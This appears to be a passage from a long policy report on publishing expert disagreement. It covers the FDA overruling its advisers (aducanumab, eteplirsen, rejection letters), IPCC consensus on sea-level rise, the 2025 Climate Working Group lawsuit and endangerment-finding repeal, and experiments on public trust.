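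### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory committees. Zhang and colleagues examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency departed from the advice 22 percent of the time (*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, 2019). Daval, Teng and colleagues counted 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and could compare a vote with a later decision in 298 of them. The two conflicted in 36 cases, or 12 percent (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the agency's action matched the recommendation in 75 of 88 meetings.

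The two larger studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, mainly because their follow-up periods differed. Zhang and colleagues looked one year ahead and found that three quarters of the FDA's departures from its advisers' recommendations were stricter. Daval and colleagues found mostly approvals after negative votes, and their figures for new drugs show what happens over a longer period.

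| Conflict between vote and decision | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee favored the drug, FDA had not approved it | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee opposed the drug, FDA had approved it | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter in 22 of the 30 conflicts. By November 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25. (The totals in the last column are smaller because it leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.) Many of the late approvals may have rested on new evidence, since the median delay between a negative vote and approval was almost two years. But the agency seldom asked the committee about that evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, and approved all eight. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this as an effort to avoid outside scrutiny. That is possible,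 but meetings are also slow and expensive, and the voting records can't show the agency's motive.

High agreement between advisers and the FDA does not prove that the advisers' votes change its decisions. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may predict what the agency was already going to do, or that the agency may organize the meeting to get the answer it wants.

Votes on the safety of drugs already on the market were an exception. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, quotes Zhang as saying that the FDA departed from 13 of 27 such votes, and that in 12 of those 13 cases it did less than the committee had recommended. Departures were more common when the committee was divided, but were not associated with media coverage.

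Approval soon after a clearly negative vote is rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes a study that found only six approvals in six years that followed a negative vote. The best-known is for an Alzheimer's drug, whose history may therefore be a poor guide to what follows an ordinary disagreement.

### The two aducanumab trials

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in all. In March 2019 the company stopped both early because an independent monitoring board had concluded that the drug was unlikely to help. Seven months later, after analyzing data that had come in since, Biogen announced that the drug had worked in EMERGE and failed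 in ENGAGE.

The effect in EMERGE was small. Patients on the placebo worsened by an average of 1.74 points on an 18-point dementia scale, and those on the high dose worsened by about 0.4 points less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did no better than those on the placebo.

The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but its statisticians did not. Biogen had raised the dose for some patients partway through the trials. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, argued that EMERGE's placebo group might by chance have declined unusually fast after this change, which would make the drug look effective. The agency gave both reviews to its advisory committee, which met in public in November 2020. Ten members voted that EMERGE could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

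The dispute then reached the agency's leaders, who met on April 26, 2021 to discuss accelerated approval, according to Fierce Biotech. This pathway lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The heads of the drug, biologics and cancer centers supported accelerated approval, but Sylva Collins, head of the biostatistics office, thought the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval.

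On June 7, 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid. The committee had not discussed accelerated approval. Three of its members resigned within days. Bhaskar and Carpenter (2023), in *What Should Be Clinicians' Roles in Regulatory Assessment of Prospective Interventions' Risks*, name them as Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim.

On June 22 the agency released 83 pages of memos, sooner than usual. The Hospitalist reported that Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the drug center, told staff the "fierce public debate" had made her feel she should explain the decision. She wrote that scientific disagreement "should be celebrated". In one memo, Peter Stein, who ran the office of new drugs, replied to Massie that she had compared selected groups of patients instead of the full treatment groups, and that the drug's apparent effect was much the same before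 and after the change in dose. But the release was lopsided. It consisted mostly of senior officials' exchanges, and Fox Business' *FDA approved Biogen Alzheimer's drug despite some staff concerns* noted that it contained only portions of the statisticians' dissenting analysis.

### Did the memos or the approval do the damage?

Aducanumab then failed commercially, and the approval embarrassed the FDA. The dates and the stated reasons help show how much of this the memos caused.

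| Date | Event | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 7–10, 2021 | Three advisers resign | Approval against the committee's advice |
| June 2021 | Two House committees announce an inquiry | The approval and the price |
| July 2021 | The FDA's acting head requests an outside investigation | Staff contacts with Biogen |
| July 2021 | Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai decline to give the drug | Doubts about the drug and its approval |
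| April 2022 | Medicare limits coverage to patients in clinical trials | Unproven benefit and known risks |
| December 2022 | House staff publish their report, and Congress tightens accelerated approval | Weak documentation and slow confirmatory trials |
| January 2024 | Biogen announces that it will abandon the drug | A shift of resources to other Alzheimer's treatments |

The release of the memos cannot have caused the resignations, which came almost two weeks earlier. Before the release, the consumer group Public Citizen had also demanded the removal of three FDA officials.

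Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, probably did not need the memos either. The drug's list price was $56,000 a year, and Biogen thought as many as two million Americans might benefit. Treating even a tenth of them would have cost more than $11 billion a year. Medicare based its restriction on the weak evidence of benefit and the risk of harm, including swelling and bleeding in the brain. It could read about both in the trial results and the committee's papers.

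The House inquiry is harder to separate from the memos because it began within days of their release. But its report dealt largely with Biogen's pricing plans and how closely the FDA had worked with the company. It criticized the FDA for failing to document some of their contacts and for switching to accelerated approval after considering it for only three weeks. The memos did describe two meetings in 2019 at which the FDA and Biogen discussed how to rescue the trials, and this may have given investigators some leads.

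The 2022 law lets the FDA require a company to begin a confirmatory trial before its drug receives accelerated approval, and gives the agency a faster way to withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Aducanumab added to the pressure for these changes, but the agency was already worried about cancer drugs that had stayed on the market after their confirmatory trials failed. Congress would have had reason to act even if every official had agreed about aducanumab.

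The memos probably made little difference, largely because the publication of Massie's review had already revealed the main dispute in November 2020, seven months before the approval. That earlier publication mattered more, because without it doctors and Medicare officials would have had much less reason to doubt the clinical reviewers' favorable account. The dissent failed to persuade the FDA, but it was useful to those deciding whether to prescribe the drug or pay for it.

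Few patients ever took aducanumab. Analysts had expected sales of $946 million in 2022, but sales were under $10 million, even though Biogen had halved the price. The price, the coverage limits and the failed trial all contributed, so nobody can say how much the published dissent reduced prescribing. Later safety reports are little help in judging whether the dissenters were right, because so few patients took the drug and because the dissenters' main objection was that it might not work.

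The effect on trust is just as unclear. Trust in the FDA had been falling since the start of the pandemic. Bhaskar and Carpenter think doctors' protests may erode it further in the short run but may also help the public understand how drug approval should work. Polls can't separate the effect of the memos from the effects of the approval, the price and the pandemic, though experiments that show people a dispute and measure their reactions can get closer to isolating it.

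European regulators reached the opposite verdict on the drug. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* reports that the EMA found the trial results inconsistent, doubted that removing amyloid helped patients, and concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022. Critics of the FDA's approval could therefore cite the EMA's findings, whether or not the FDA published its own staff's doubts.

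### Outsiders check the dissenters

Publishing the reviews also let outsiders look for mistakes in the dissent. In *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (2023), Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues compared the statistical and clinical reviews and found errors in both. They work for a company that consults on Alzheimer's trials, so they have a stake in the subject, but readers can check their argument against the reviews.

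Their clearest finding concerns the order of the tests in EMERGE. If a trial measures enough outcomes, one of them will eventually look good by chance, so the designers decide in advance which results will count. The statistical review assumed that testing had to stop once the low dose failed, which would have ruled out three favorable secondary results for the high dose. But under the plan that the FDA had accepted in 2015, testing of the high dose could continue. All three results then counted as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0493, 0.0097 and 0.0006. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing, and the usual limit is 0.05.)

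Dickson and colleagues also thought the clinical reviewers had gone too far in the other direction by claiming that the failed trial did not detract from the successful one.

They then combined the trial's four outcome measures in a single test:

Z = z̄ / √((1 + ρ(k − 1)) / k)

Here z̄ is the average strength of the separate results, k is the number of measures, and ρ is how closely the measures are correlated. Closely correlated measures provide less independent evidence, so a higher ρ weakens the result. The team assumed that ρ was 0.3 and got a p-value of 0.0001 for EMERGE. But they also reported that earlier trials had found correlations of about 0.5, and using that value raises the p-value to roughly 0.001. The team's assumption made the evidence for the drug look stronger, but EMERGE's result is still strong at the higher value, and ENGAGE's failure is a bigger problem than the choice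 of ρ.

This is the kind of outside scrutiny that supporters of publication hope for. It relied mainly on papers the FDA had released for the 2020 committee meeting, but it appeared in 2023, two years after the approval. A similar analysis in early 2021 could have helped officials decide which of the statisticians' objections to take seriously.

### Eteplirsen and Elevidys

An earlier case suggests that regulators can publish a frank record of internal conflict without causing a crisis. In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a treatment for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys muscle because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscle fibers need. Average dystrophin rose from 0.16 percent to 0.44 percent of the normal level in the 12 boys whose results the agency relied on.

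Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug center, thought eteplirsen was reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" and appealed her decision to approve it. Robert Califf, the commissioner, let the decision stand. When the agency approved the drug, it published his ruling and both sides' arguments. Califf also suggested that an influential paper on eteplirsen might need to be corrected or retracted.

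Critics attacked the decision, and at least one large insurer at first refused to pay for eteplirsen. But sales passed $150 million in 2017, at a price of around $300,000 a year per patient. The drug stayed on the market even though the published objections were at least as harsh as those to aducanumab. One important difference is that eteplirsen suits only about one in eight boys with a rare disease, so it didn't threaten Medicare's budget as aducanumab did. This is another reason to think the cost of aducanumab did more damage than the publication of the FDA's arguments.

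Both cases also offer some evidence about candor. Massie and Unger wrote bluntly even though they had good reason to expect publication. The published record would not reveal reviewers who softened their objections, but the improvement in FDA staff surveys that Harrison noted at the NRC also suggests that visibility does not always silence people.

The same kind of dispute arose in 2023 over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne made by the company that sells eteplirsen. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* recounts that several groups complained that FDA leaders had ignored staff who thought the drug did not meet the agency's standards. In 2025 two boys died of liver failure after treatment, and the FDA later restricted the drug's use. The staff's main objection had been that the evidence of benefit was weak, so the deaths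 do not show that they were right. But patients have less reason to accept a risk of serious harm when nobody is sure that the drug works.

The Federation interviewed 30 current and former committee members in 2024, and several wanted leaders to explain why they proceed despite objections. In a separate survey of more than 400 members, 94 percent said the FDA should have a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee's advice. The FDA has a formal process for staff disputes, but each center can choose which recommended practices to adopt.

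### More rejection letters, fewer committees

In 2025 the FDA began to publish much more about the drugs it rejects. It explains each rejection to the company in a complete response letter. The agency had traditionally kept these letters confidential, which let companies choose what to reveal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* cites an FDA study of 61 letters, which found that the companies' press releases mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for rejection.

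The FDA published about 200 letters in July 2025, then promised to release future ones promptly and posted another 89. Since then the policy has started and stopped repeatedly. In April 2026 the agency paused it after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, filed a petition arguing that the practice "contravenes decades of agency practice" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Fierce Biotech reported that the agency posted 14 more letters in July. Most were about manufacturing problems, and PharmaVoice found some so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. In *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published on October 2, the FDA recommitted itself to openness about its reasons. By November 12 it seemed to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*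 (2026).

According to RAPS's *Expert*, one industry lawyer argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and may hinder its discussions with companies. The agency planned to answer the legal objection with a new rule giving it clearer authority. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the rule was due to be proposed in October 2026. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who had favored publishing the letters, later said he dropped the idea because removing trade secrets would take too many staff.

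Even if the FDA published every rejection letter promptly, the letters would reveal little about dissent among its own assessors. A rejection letter gives the agency's single official view, so the only disagreement it shows is between the FDA and the company. If three reviewers wanted to approve a drug and their director overruled them, the FDA would normally leave that out of the letter.

Meanwhile, the FDA has held fewer public meetings where outside experts debate drugs. It held 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. In one more recent case, the FDA rejected a cell therapy for a muscle disease a month after it "hastily cancelled" a committee meeting, according to Citeline's *EU CHMP Opinions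 and MAA Updates*. The public got the agency's conclusion without hearing outside experts debate it. McCaughan (2026), in *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency*, asked where the committees fit into the agency's new openness.

Leaders have also overruled reviewers to impose stricter limits. In 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine center, limited two COVID-19 vaccines to narrower groups than the agency's reviewers had supported. The memos recording this disagreement became public because the FDA had approved the vaccines. If Prasad had rejected them, the law would not have required the agency to publish the reviewers' case for approval.

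The recent policy on rejection letters also depended heavily on one person. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed it, left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency got another acting head on December 1. Some analysts expect it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). A new commissioner can drop a predecessor's publication policy within weeks, but only Congress can repeal the 2007 requirement to publish the reviews of approved drugs.

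## Did recorded disagreement among climate scientists delay or sharpen policy?

FDA reviewers each write their own report, but climate science usually reaches governments as a single agreed text. The most important of these texts come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments that has published major assessments since 1990. The IPCC does not regulate, but regulators rely on its reports. The reports were among the main evidence for the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles.

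Scientists have published objections to the IPCC's agreed text from both sides. In 2007, several IPCC authors complained that the text understated how far the sea might rise. In 2025, the US government published a report by five scientists who thought the dangers of warming were overstated.

### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses the authors, who assess published research instead of doing their own. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Each chapter has review editors, whom Dessler compares to auditors in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026). They check that the authors have answered every comment by changing the text or giving a valid scientific reason not to. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors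 make sure each change matches the chapters.

The rules tell authors to describe conflicting scientific views, and allow a government that objects to the summary to have its objection recorded. But when authors can't agree on a sentence, the easiest solution is to drop it. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* reports that authors sometimes omit hotly debated points to get their main points across.

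IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. These definitions avoid the confusion over such words that Morgan found among the EPA's advisers.

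Even so, readers cannot learn from a rating of "low agreement" who disagrees or why. And a "likely" range for sea level rise can leave out up to a third of the probability. If a full third is left out and split evenly above and below the range, the sea has a one in six chance of rising above it. A city that builds its sea wall for the top of the range accepts that risk, perhaps without knowing it.

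*Scientific Consensus-Seeking* describes two complaints about this process. Some scientists think the search for agreement makes the IPCC's conclusions too cautious, while some philosophers think it conceals legitimate disagreement. An assessment could have either problem without the other.

### Asking scientists one at a time

In the 1990s Morgan and his colleague David Keith separately interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists. Their *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995) gave each scientist's probabilities for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The IPCC's range was then 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Fifteen put most of their probability in or near that range, though several saw a real chance of more than 4.5 degrees. The sixteenth was nearly sure that the warming would be about 0.3 degrees.

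The IPCC's range did not show readers that one of the sixteen scientists was a skeptic, or how seriously the others took extreme warming. The IPCC now considers it virtually certain that climate sensitivity is above 1.5 degrees, so the skeptic was almost certainly wrong. Still, publishing the skeptic's estimate did little to distort the overall picture. If the other fifteen averaged 3 degrees, including the skeptic lowers the average only to about 2.8. In the nuclear disputes, one outlier could decide the verdict, because estimates of rare accidents can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

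Interviews like these have some advantages over committee drafting. The US Climate Change Science Program's draft guide to handling uncertainty (CCSP, 2008) notes that social pressure in a group can limit discussion of extreme views. Millner and colleagues add that experts can allow for known flaws in the climate models.

*Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) was the most influential elicitation on sea level. The researchers brought together 22 ice-sheet specialists in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Europe. Each specialist first answered test questions whose answers the researchers knew. The specialists then estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level. Each gave a middle value, a low value they thought had only a 5 percent chance of being too high,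 and a high value they thought had only a 5 percent chance of being too low. The researchers gave more weight to specialists who had done well on the test questions.

If the world warmed by 2 degrees, the combined median was 26 centimeters by 2100, with a 5 percent chance of more than 81. For 5 degrees, the median was 51 centimeters, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178. Adding melting glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater brought the total for 5 degrees to a median of 111 centimeters, with a 5 percent chance of more than 238. The top of the IPCC's likely range in 2013 was 98 centimeters. The specialists had also become less certain since 2013 despite further research, mainly because they had learned of more ways the ice might collapse.

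### The ice that the 2007 report left out

Ice sheets raise the sea by melting and by sliding into it, and the sliding is much harder to predict. By the mid-2000s, satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up in ways the models could not reproduce. The IPCC's 2007 report therefore gave a range of 18 to 59 centimeters of sea-level rise for the 2090s that excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The report stated this exclusion openly and added that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimeters, and that larger rises could not be ruled out. But the top of the previous report's range had been 88 centimeters, so someone who compared only the two ranges might have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

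That September, in *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome, and that the numbers for that outcome then became fixed in policymakers' minds. They wrote that now that the basic science was widely accepted, governments also needed to understand "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay". Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, blamed a wider habit of caution among researchers and warned, "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters."

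Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote in their summary only that consensus may leave out the extremes, but some readers went further. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* said that the consensus "most likely underestimates" future climate impacts.

A letter published in January 2008 objected that Oppenheimer and colleagues had misleadingly suggested that a premature drive for consensus led the IPCC to understate the risk, according to the summary in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). The letter had a point, since the 2007 report did disclose what it had left out. But Oppenheimer and colleagues were right about how a headline range affects people who never read the caveat. The NRC had learned the same thing from the summary of its *Reactor Safety Study*.

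Researchers soon tried to estimate the most that the missing ice could add to sea level. In the first paper to attempt this, Pfeffer and colleagues calculated how fast the glaciers would have to flow to produce a given rise, and concluded that anything above 2 meters by 2100 was physically implausible. RealClimate (2008) described the paper as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) reported on a survey of sea-level specialists that suggested the IPCC's earlier projections had been too low.

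The IPCC's own figures changed as follows. The reports use slightly different baselines and definitions, so small differences between them mean little.

| IPCC report | Top of the main range, around 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 88 cm | Left out for West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 59 cm | Left out |
| 2013 | 98 cm | Included, except for a collapse of parts of Antarctica |
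| 2021 | 101 cm | Partly included, with a separate high-end outcome |

The separate outcome in the 2021 report was a sea level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 if emissions were very high. The authors had low confidence in it but wrote that they could not rule it out. They drew partly on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues, so the views of individual experts entered the consensus text 14 years after the objection.

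The critics were also involved in this. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, helped run the 2019 elicitation, and led the sea-level chapter of an IPCC special report that year. Satellite records and ice models improved over the same period, so the IPCC might have added a high-end outcome even if nobody had published an objection.

### What coastal planners did

Planners began considering higher sea levels before the IPCC raised its projections. In 2008, a committee appointed by the Dutch government advised it to prepare for a rise of up to 1.3 meters by 2100. Britain's official projections of 2009 added an extreme scenario of 0.93 to 1.9 meters. That July, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's coastal defenses, told its planners to test projects against three rates of sea-level rise, the highest reaching 1.5 meters by 2100. The Corps explained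 that it had set this figure above the IPCC's upper limits of 2001 and 2007 to allow for rapid ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica.

The Corps's explanation shows that it was responding to the gap in the consensus range, but not whether the published objection, the glacier research or the IPCC's own caveat persuaded it. Still, a planner who had seen only the 59-centimeter figure would have had no reason to add almost a meter.

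Governments later lowered some of their highest scenarios for sea-level rise. US federal agencies used a highest scenario of 2 meters in 2012, raised it to 2.5 meters in 2017, and returned to 2 meters in 2022 because 2.5 meters had come to seem less plausible. California's 2018 guidance included an extreme scenario of about 10 feet by 2100. The state dropped it in 2024, leaving a highest scenario of 6.6 feet.

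These reversals are a drawback of publishing extremes, since a project designed for 10 feet is more expensive than one designed for 6.6. They also suggest that planners can revise a high-end figure without discarding the rest of the science. Nobody will know for decades which figure was closest, and cities don't always build to official guidance.

### Five scientists chosen by the energy secretary

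The 2025 dispute began with a political decision. On January 20, President Trump ordered a review of whether the endangerment finding was legal and still applicable. On February 19, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin recommended reconsidering the finding, according to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

In March, the Energy Department created a Climate Working Group of five people known for their skepticism of mainstream climate science, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally picked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. That spring the White House also dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated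 federal law, judge rules* (2026).

The group worked in secret and gave the EPA a draft in May. In its final report, the group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the damage would probably be smaller than most people believe, and that US policy could have only a direct effect on the global climate too small to detect. On July 29, the EPA signed its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. Besides making legal arguments, the agency argued that the scientific evidence did not support the finding, and it used the group's report to defend that claim.

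The department said it wanted to bring "clarity and balance" to climate science. But Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that emails show the group was charged with providing a scientific record for the repeal.

Dessler and other scientists answered with a review of about 450 pages. They accused the group of quoting research selectively, omitting contrary results and making simple errors. Dessler calls the report propaganda for fossil fuels and likens it to the tobacco industry's manufactured doubt. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in their own 135-page assessment that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

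### The ruling on how the group was formed

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise federal agencies to be open to the public and balanced in membership. The government argued that the Climate Working Group was exempt because it had met only to exchange facts or information. Judge William Young rejected this argument on September 17, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. He did not block use of the report, partly because the plaintiffs had already commented on it and could challenge any later rule that relied on it.

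The government eventually stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law's openness rules, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records within two weeks, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. The government withheld some of them, citing the deliberative process privilege that had protected the wildlife agencies' drafts from the Sierra Club. In January 2026 Young ordered it to release some of these records, and then 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. He reasoned that the public had been shut out of the committee's work and that the public's interest in accountability outweighed the employees' privacy.

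Critics of publication might worry about those employees, who had reason to think their comments would stay private. An open committee could have told them in advance whether their comments would be published.

The final judgment, on January 30, declared that the group was not exempt from the law. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". But according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young also held that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' harm. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he had seen no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. The ruling concerned how the government had formed and run the group, not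 whether its scientific claims were right.

### What the report contributed to the repeal

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all the greenhouse gas limits on vehicles that depended on it. The agency did not use the scientific argument in the final rule, and wrote in a footnote that "in light of concerns raised by some commenters" it was not relying on the group's report for any aspect of its decision. It had received about 572,000 written comments. Guillén and Chemnick describe the National Academies' assessment as the most powerful criticism of the proposal's science, and environmentalists had warned that ignoring it could hurt the agency in court.

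The repeal rests instead on the EPA's interpretation of the Clean Air Act. The agency now argues that the law covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly authorized it to decide how the country should respond to climate change. It also argues that regulation would be futile, estimating that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037 degrees and sea-level rise by 1.4 centimeters by 2100.

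Public criticism therefore removed one argument for the repeal but did not prevent it. The report is very unlikely to have caused the repeal, because Zeldin had recommended reconsidering the finding before the group existed, and the final version did not rely on the report. The report may have helped the administration defend the proposal in public, but there is no good way to measure that.

The EPA had a good reason to avoid a fight over science. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the endangerment finding against opponents who called the evidence too uncertain. The legal test is whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, so the EPA did not have to prove harm beyond dispute, and a few dissenting scientists were not enough to defeat the finding. A consensus backed by thousands of studies had made the finding hard to attack on the evidence, but it did not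 protect the finding from a new legal theory.

Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard, that the repeal still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. The repeal's opponents are now the ones using the working group's dissenting draft report in court. On July 29, states, cities and environmental groups asked the appeals court to pause the litigation for 30 days. They said that the proposal had based its futility argument on that draft, and that the final rule had replaced the draft with an analysis whose methods and data the EPA had not previously disclosed. Menton (2026), a supporter of the repeal, quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, calls this objection "beyond trivial" and sees it as a delaying tactic.

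The repeal took effect in April 2026, so the vehicle limits are gone unless the challengers win in court. In mid-August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, complained that the court had still not scheduled arguments on the main issues. In September the EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants. According to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026), no court had reached a final decision on either repeal by early December.

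The working group may also release a revised report. Dessler wrote on November 12 that one of the report's authors had told him of a version that responds to the criticism. He wants an independent editor to check the responses point by point, as the IPCC's review editors do, and expects the group to refuse.

### Why it matters who chose the experts

Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, and 30 of them think the official risk estimate is far too high. If an agency draws five names at random, the chance that all five come from those 30 is less than one in 50 million. Readers who saw a panel of five such skeptics could therefore infer that the agency had almost certainly not chosen its members at random, but they would learn almost nothing about how many specialists share the panel's view.

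Bamber and colleagues chose their 22 specialists for their knowledge of ice sheets, asked them all the same questions, and tested their judgment before combining the answers. The specialists were not a random sample either, and different organizers might have invited different people, but a planner can learn from their answers how widely informed people differ. One of Morgan and Keith's 16 scientists was as skeptical as anyone on Wright's panel, but readers could also see the other 15 estimates and were unlikely to mistake one view for the field's.

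How dissenters were selected matters less when others can check their argument. Oppenheimer and colleagues chose themselves, as most authors do, but anyone could confirm that the range in the 2007 report left out rapid ice flow. Any specific error the five scientists claimed to have found deserved the same scrutiny, and because the Energy Department published their report, hundreds of pages of checking followed within weeks. The department could have learned more by putting the group's main claims, one at a time, to a larger panel that neither Wright nor the group's critics had picked. That would have shown which of the group's doubts other specialists shared before the EPA built a proposal on them.

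## How do people react when told that experts disagree?

The nuclear, drug and climate disputes cannot show how much a published disagreement changed public opinion, because in each case something else happened around the same time, such as a reactor accident, a $56,000 drug price or a change of president. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who reads about a dispute and who doesn't. If the two groups then differ by too much to be chance, the difference must come from what they read.

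Most of these studies report the size of an effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large. If reading about a dispute lowers trust by 0.12 standard deviations, a randomly chosen reader still has about a 47 percent chance of being more trusting than a randomly chosen person who never heard of it.

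### Conflicting experts and vague experts

Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. They might both put the chance of a serious fault between 10 and 50 percent, or one might say 10 percent and the other 50. A driver learns about equally little in both cases, but the engineers disagree only in the second.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred vague sources that agreed over sources that contradicted each other, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. But when the possible outcome was bad, their preferences split almost evenly. Safety assessors mostly deal with bad outcomes, so people may dislike conflict among assessors less than the general result suggests.

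People's dislike of conflicting estimates also depends on what they can compare them with. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment with gambles for money. In some gambles, two sources gave different chances of winning, such as 25 and 75 percent, and in others the chance was a range from 25 to 75 percent. Participants who had to choose between the two kinds overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting sources. But when they compared either kind with a smaller, certain payment, they treated conflict and vagueness alike. Someone who reads about a regulator's split panel usually has no vague but unanimous panel to compare it with. A customer choosing between two AI developers might have that comparison if one publishes its reviewers' disagreements and the other publishes a vague joint statement.

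*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) tested support for regulation directly, in a survey experiment that varied how certain scientists were said to be about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for policy, whatever the respondents' socioeconomic background. This is some of the best experimental evidence against publishing disagreement, because a regulator backed by nine of ten assessors might still lose support by reporting that the tenth disagreed.

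### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied a milder admission, in which a single source says that its figure may be off. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In one, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The sentence cut average trust in the figure from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. The range cut it only to 4.31, which was not a statistically significant drop.

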